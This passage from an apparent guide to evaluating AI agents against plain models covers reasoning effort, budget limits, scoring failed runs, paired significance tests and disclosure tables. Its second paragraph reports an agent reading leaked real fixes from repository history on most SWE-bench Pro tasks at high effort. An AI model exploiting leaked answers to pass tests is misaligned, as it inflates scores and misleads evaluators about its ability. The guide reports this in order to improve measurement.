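More reasoning effort is not always better, though. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 7 of 47 game-development tasks at low effort, 19 at high effort and 18 at maximum effort, where it used 37% more reasoning tokens than at high effort. Sun and colleagues found that, on SWE-bench Pro tasks GPT-5.6-sol had solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest effort to $1.24 at the highest, partly because the agent made about twice as many calls. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. With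 reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Higher effort can also increase the benefit from leaks. With the repository's history available, GPT-5.6-sol read the real fix on 15.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest effort. At the highest setting, its score fell from 77.3% to 59.1% when Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted the network. An evaluator who compares effort levels in an environment that leaks fixes may be measuring how hard the agent searches for the leaked fix.

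### Limits that end a run early

Setting the same low limit for both systems can make the limit the main cause of the result. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. They gave it 136 short programs with bugs, with four runs per program in every condition. The agent submitted a repaired program, learned how many hidden tests the program passed, and tried again.

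In one condition, the harness ended each run at 1,532 tokens, about enough for two attempts. The share of successful runs fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, while tokens per successful run fell from 13,720 to 1,179. Runs without this limit still had a ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which 136 of the 544 runs reached.

Telling the agent about the limit did not help. To check whether any added sentence would change the results, Nabi and colleagues also tried an irrelevant one, saying that the run was part of a batch of evaluations. It raised success by 7.2 points compared with saying nothing. Agents told about the budget scored 2.8 points below those given the irrelevant sentence, with a 95% interval from 6.2 below to 0.7 above. Such a large effect from an irrelevant sentence is another reason to match prompts closely.

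When a response arrived past the limit, the harness ended the run without testing the program in it, so some failed runs may have contained a correct program. *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) describes a similar problem with time limits. One model reached the two-hour limit in 17 of its 35 sessions, often after it had produced a correct program and was trying to make it faster.

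If a user would still have the saved files when time ran out, the evaluator should grade those files. If the task requires an explicit submission, an unfinished run should count as a failure. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results and apply it to every system.

### Counting failed runs

A failed run should normally count as wrong in the main score, because a user who gets no answer has not had the task done. A second score that excludes failed runs helps show whether the system gave bad answers or no answers.

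| Failure | In the main score | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Context overflow | Wrong | The score on items that fit |
| Timeout or step limit | Grade the saved or submitted work, otherwise wrong | How many runs reached the limit |
| Unparseable output | Wrong, after the same automatic repair for both systems | The score after a person reads the answers |
| Refusal | Wrong | The number of refusals and the kind of item |
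| Service or harness error | Rerun, under a rule set in advance | The number of reruns |

A failure should not be recorded as a valid answer by default. In a vulnerability test, recording unreadable output as "not vulnerable" gives the system credit whenever the function is safe. A refusal differs from a permitted answer of "unclear", which is a judgement about the item and can be correct.

The second score must leave out the same items for both systems. Suppose there are 100 items and the plain model's prompt overflows on ten of the largest. It gets 60 of the other 90 right. The agent gets 62 of those 90 right, and 2 of the ten large ones:

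| Scoring rule | Plain model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures count as wrong | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Each system's own failures left out | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| The ten items left out for both | 66.7% | 68.9% |

The plain model wrongly comes out ahead in the second row because its score no longer includes the ten hardest items, while the agent's still does. Härtel's security-review scores have the same problem when each system's failures are left out, because overflow affected only the plain models.

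Fattha and colleagues recorded how every agent run ended. They scored five runs as empty because four reached the time limit and one gave an unreadable final answer after reaching the step limit. In six other runs, Codex deliberately returned an empty list, saying that the problem did not exist in that version of the code. Those six are answers, so grouping them with the timeouts would be misleading. Fattha and colleagues also added a step that repaired badly formatted tool calls for the LocAgent method, which otherwise stopped on many issues. Without the repair, LocAgent's score would partly have measured whether Haiku could write calls in the required format.

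A count of failures is more useful when it separates the stages at which runs failed. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) does this for 19 runs that scored zero on designing training methods for AI models. Eight ended without a usable patch, including four with an empty working folder. The other eleven submitted complete patches, but training with them did not produce a valid result.

A report should also include failed runs in the cost. *REAgent* averages token use and cost over solved issues only, and Härtel left overflow errors out of the average costs. Such averages can be far too low. If an agent solves half its tasks at $1 each and fails on the other half at $3 each, the average over solved tasks is $1, but the user pays $4 for every solved task.

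### Comparing the systems item by item

Because both systems attempt the same items, an evaluator can compare their answers item by item. Suppose an agent and a plain model answer 300 questions:

| | Plain model right | Plain model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 170 | 30 |
| Agent wrong | 20 | 80 |

The agent scores 66.7% and the plain model 63.3%, a gap of 3.3 points. The gap comes entirely from the 50 items that only one system got right, 30 for the agent and 20 for the plain model.

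If the systems were equally good, each of these 50 items would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 20, in either direction, would then occur with probability about 0.20, so it would be unsurprising. This probability is the p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test.

The 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from about 1.3 points in the plain model's favour to 7.9 points in the agent's. Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would widen the interval, which would then run from 4.3 points in the plain model's favour to 11.0 in the agent's.

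The two overall scores are not enough to calculate either result. If only the agent had been right on 12 items and only the plain model on 2, the gap would still be 3.3 points, but the p-value would be 0.013. Evaluators should therefore publish each system's answer to every item or, failing that, the four counts in the table.

#### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The agent could still be nearly eight points better, so a p-value of 0.20 is not evidence that the systems perform equally well. If the systems disagreed in the same proportions, an evaluator would need roughly 1,200 items for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3.3 points.

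To claim that two systems are practically equal, an evaluator should decide in advance on a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then check that the whole interval lies within it. With a five-point margin, the interval in the example is too wide. Nabi and colleagues set their margin at ten points before the main test. Their interval for telling the agent about its budget, −6.2 to +0.7, lies within that margin, so they can rule out a benefit of ten points. Ten points is a generous margin, however, and a smaller harm remains possible.

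A test can also show no difference because it is too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for an agent at five effort levels on two tasks. The paper does not conclude that effort is irrelevant, because the agent already had full marks at the default setting. The two apparent failures on one task, which had suggested room for improvement, were errors in the program that checked the answers.

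The choice of average can also affect significance. Fattha and colleagues' specialist agents lowered F1 by 0.031 (interval −0.052 to −0.012) when all files counted equally, and by 0.013 (interval −0.033 to +0.008) when all issues counted equally. Only the first interval excludes zero. The researchers report both averages and adjust their tests for the 21 comparisons they planned. Without an adjustment, about one of the 21 would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the methods differed.

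#### Repeated runs

With only one run per item, a difference between systems can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per effort level. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort on Terminal-Bench from high to extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort, but no longer solved eight others, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. McNemar's test on these changes gives a p-value of 0.58, so the drop is no evidence that the extra effort did harm.

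Evaluators can't always remove this variation by changing the settings. Mehta reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any temperature other than the default. Evaluators can instead run each item several times and average the results.

Running the same tasks again does not replace adding more tasks, because a hard task tends to be hard every time. Nabi and colleagues' 544 runs per condition came from 136 programs. They calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing programs at random and keeping each program's runs together, as Fattha and colleagues did with issues. Treating the 544 runs as separate tasks would make the intervals too narrow.

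### What evaluators disclose

Ranking models with a common harness makes them easier to compare with each other, but it doesn't show what the agent loop adds, because every model works as an agent. The SWE-bench leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent and gives the model only a command shell. Li and colleagues chose the same setting for their altered repositories to limit differences in agent design. Reporting costs and token counts, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, also shows when a higher score required more spending.

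Individual studies can disclose much more. Fattha and colleagues published their predictions, tool logs, prompts and a record of how each run ended. They recommend that other researchers report what history and network access the agents had, how they defined the correct files, and the paired intervals for any differences.

Nabi and colleagues wrote and dated their plan before the main experiment but did not deposit it with an outside registry. They list their later changes, including replacing a planned test on large repositories that they could not afford to run. They also disclose that they used a planned alternative instead of fitting the statistical model they had originally chosen. These disclosures let readers distinguish the planned analysis from later decisions.

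Mehta found that Google's Antigravity agent adds a long system prompt that users do not normally see. Two products may therefore differ in hidden instructions as well as in models and tools. An evaluator who can't obtain those instructions should state that they are unknown. Mehta also recommends reporting first attempts separately from results after correction. Opus 4.7's share of perfect first attempts rose from 28% at high effort to 89% at xHigh, while its average score after corrections rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42.

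The table below lists what a comparison between a plain model and an agent should disclose, with invented entries for a test on classifying commits:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Everything each system could obtain, including results from running code | Plain: message and diff. Agent: the same, plus the repository |
| Information read | What entered each prompt, from saved logs | The agent opened a file outside the diff for 41% of commits |
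| Prompt differences | The full prompts and every difference between them | The agent's prompt adds tool descriptions and a rule for submitting |
| Model and tools | Dated model version, effort setting, harness version and tools | Same model and effort for both; agent has a command shell |
| History and network access | What the agent could reach and how the evaluator checked | History up to the commit; no network; all commands logged |
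| Budget | Limits and actual use in tokens, money, time and calls, including preparation | Plain: 9 votes, 3 cents. Agent: up to 50 steps, 8 cents on average |
| Failures | Counts by type, the scoring rule, and scores with and without them | 4 overflows and 2 timeouts, all counted as wrong |
| Label evidence | What the annotators saw and how the evaluator checked disputed labels | Two annotators read the message and diff without seeing the systems' answers |
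| Uncertainty | Items, runs per item, paired counts and an interval | 300 commits, 3 runs each, gap of 3.3 points with its paired interval |
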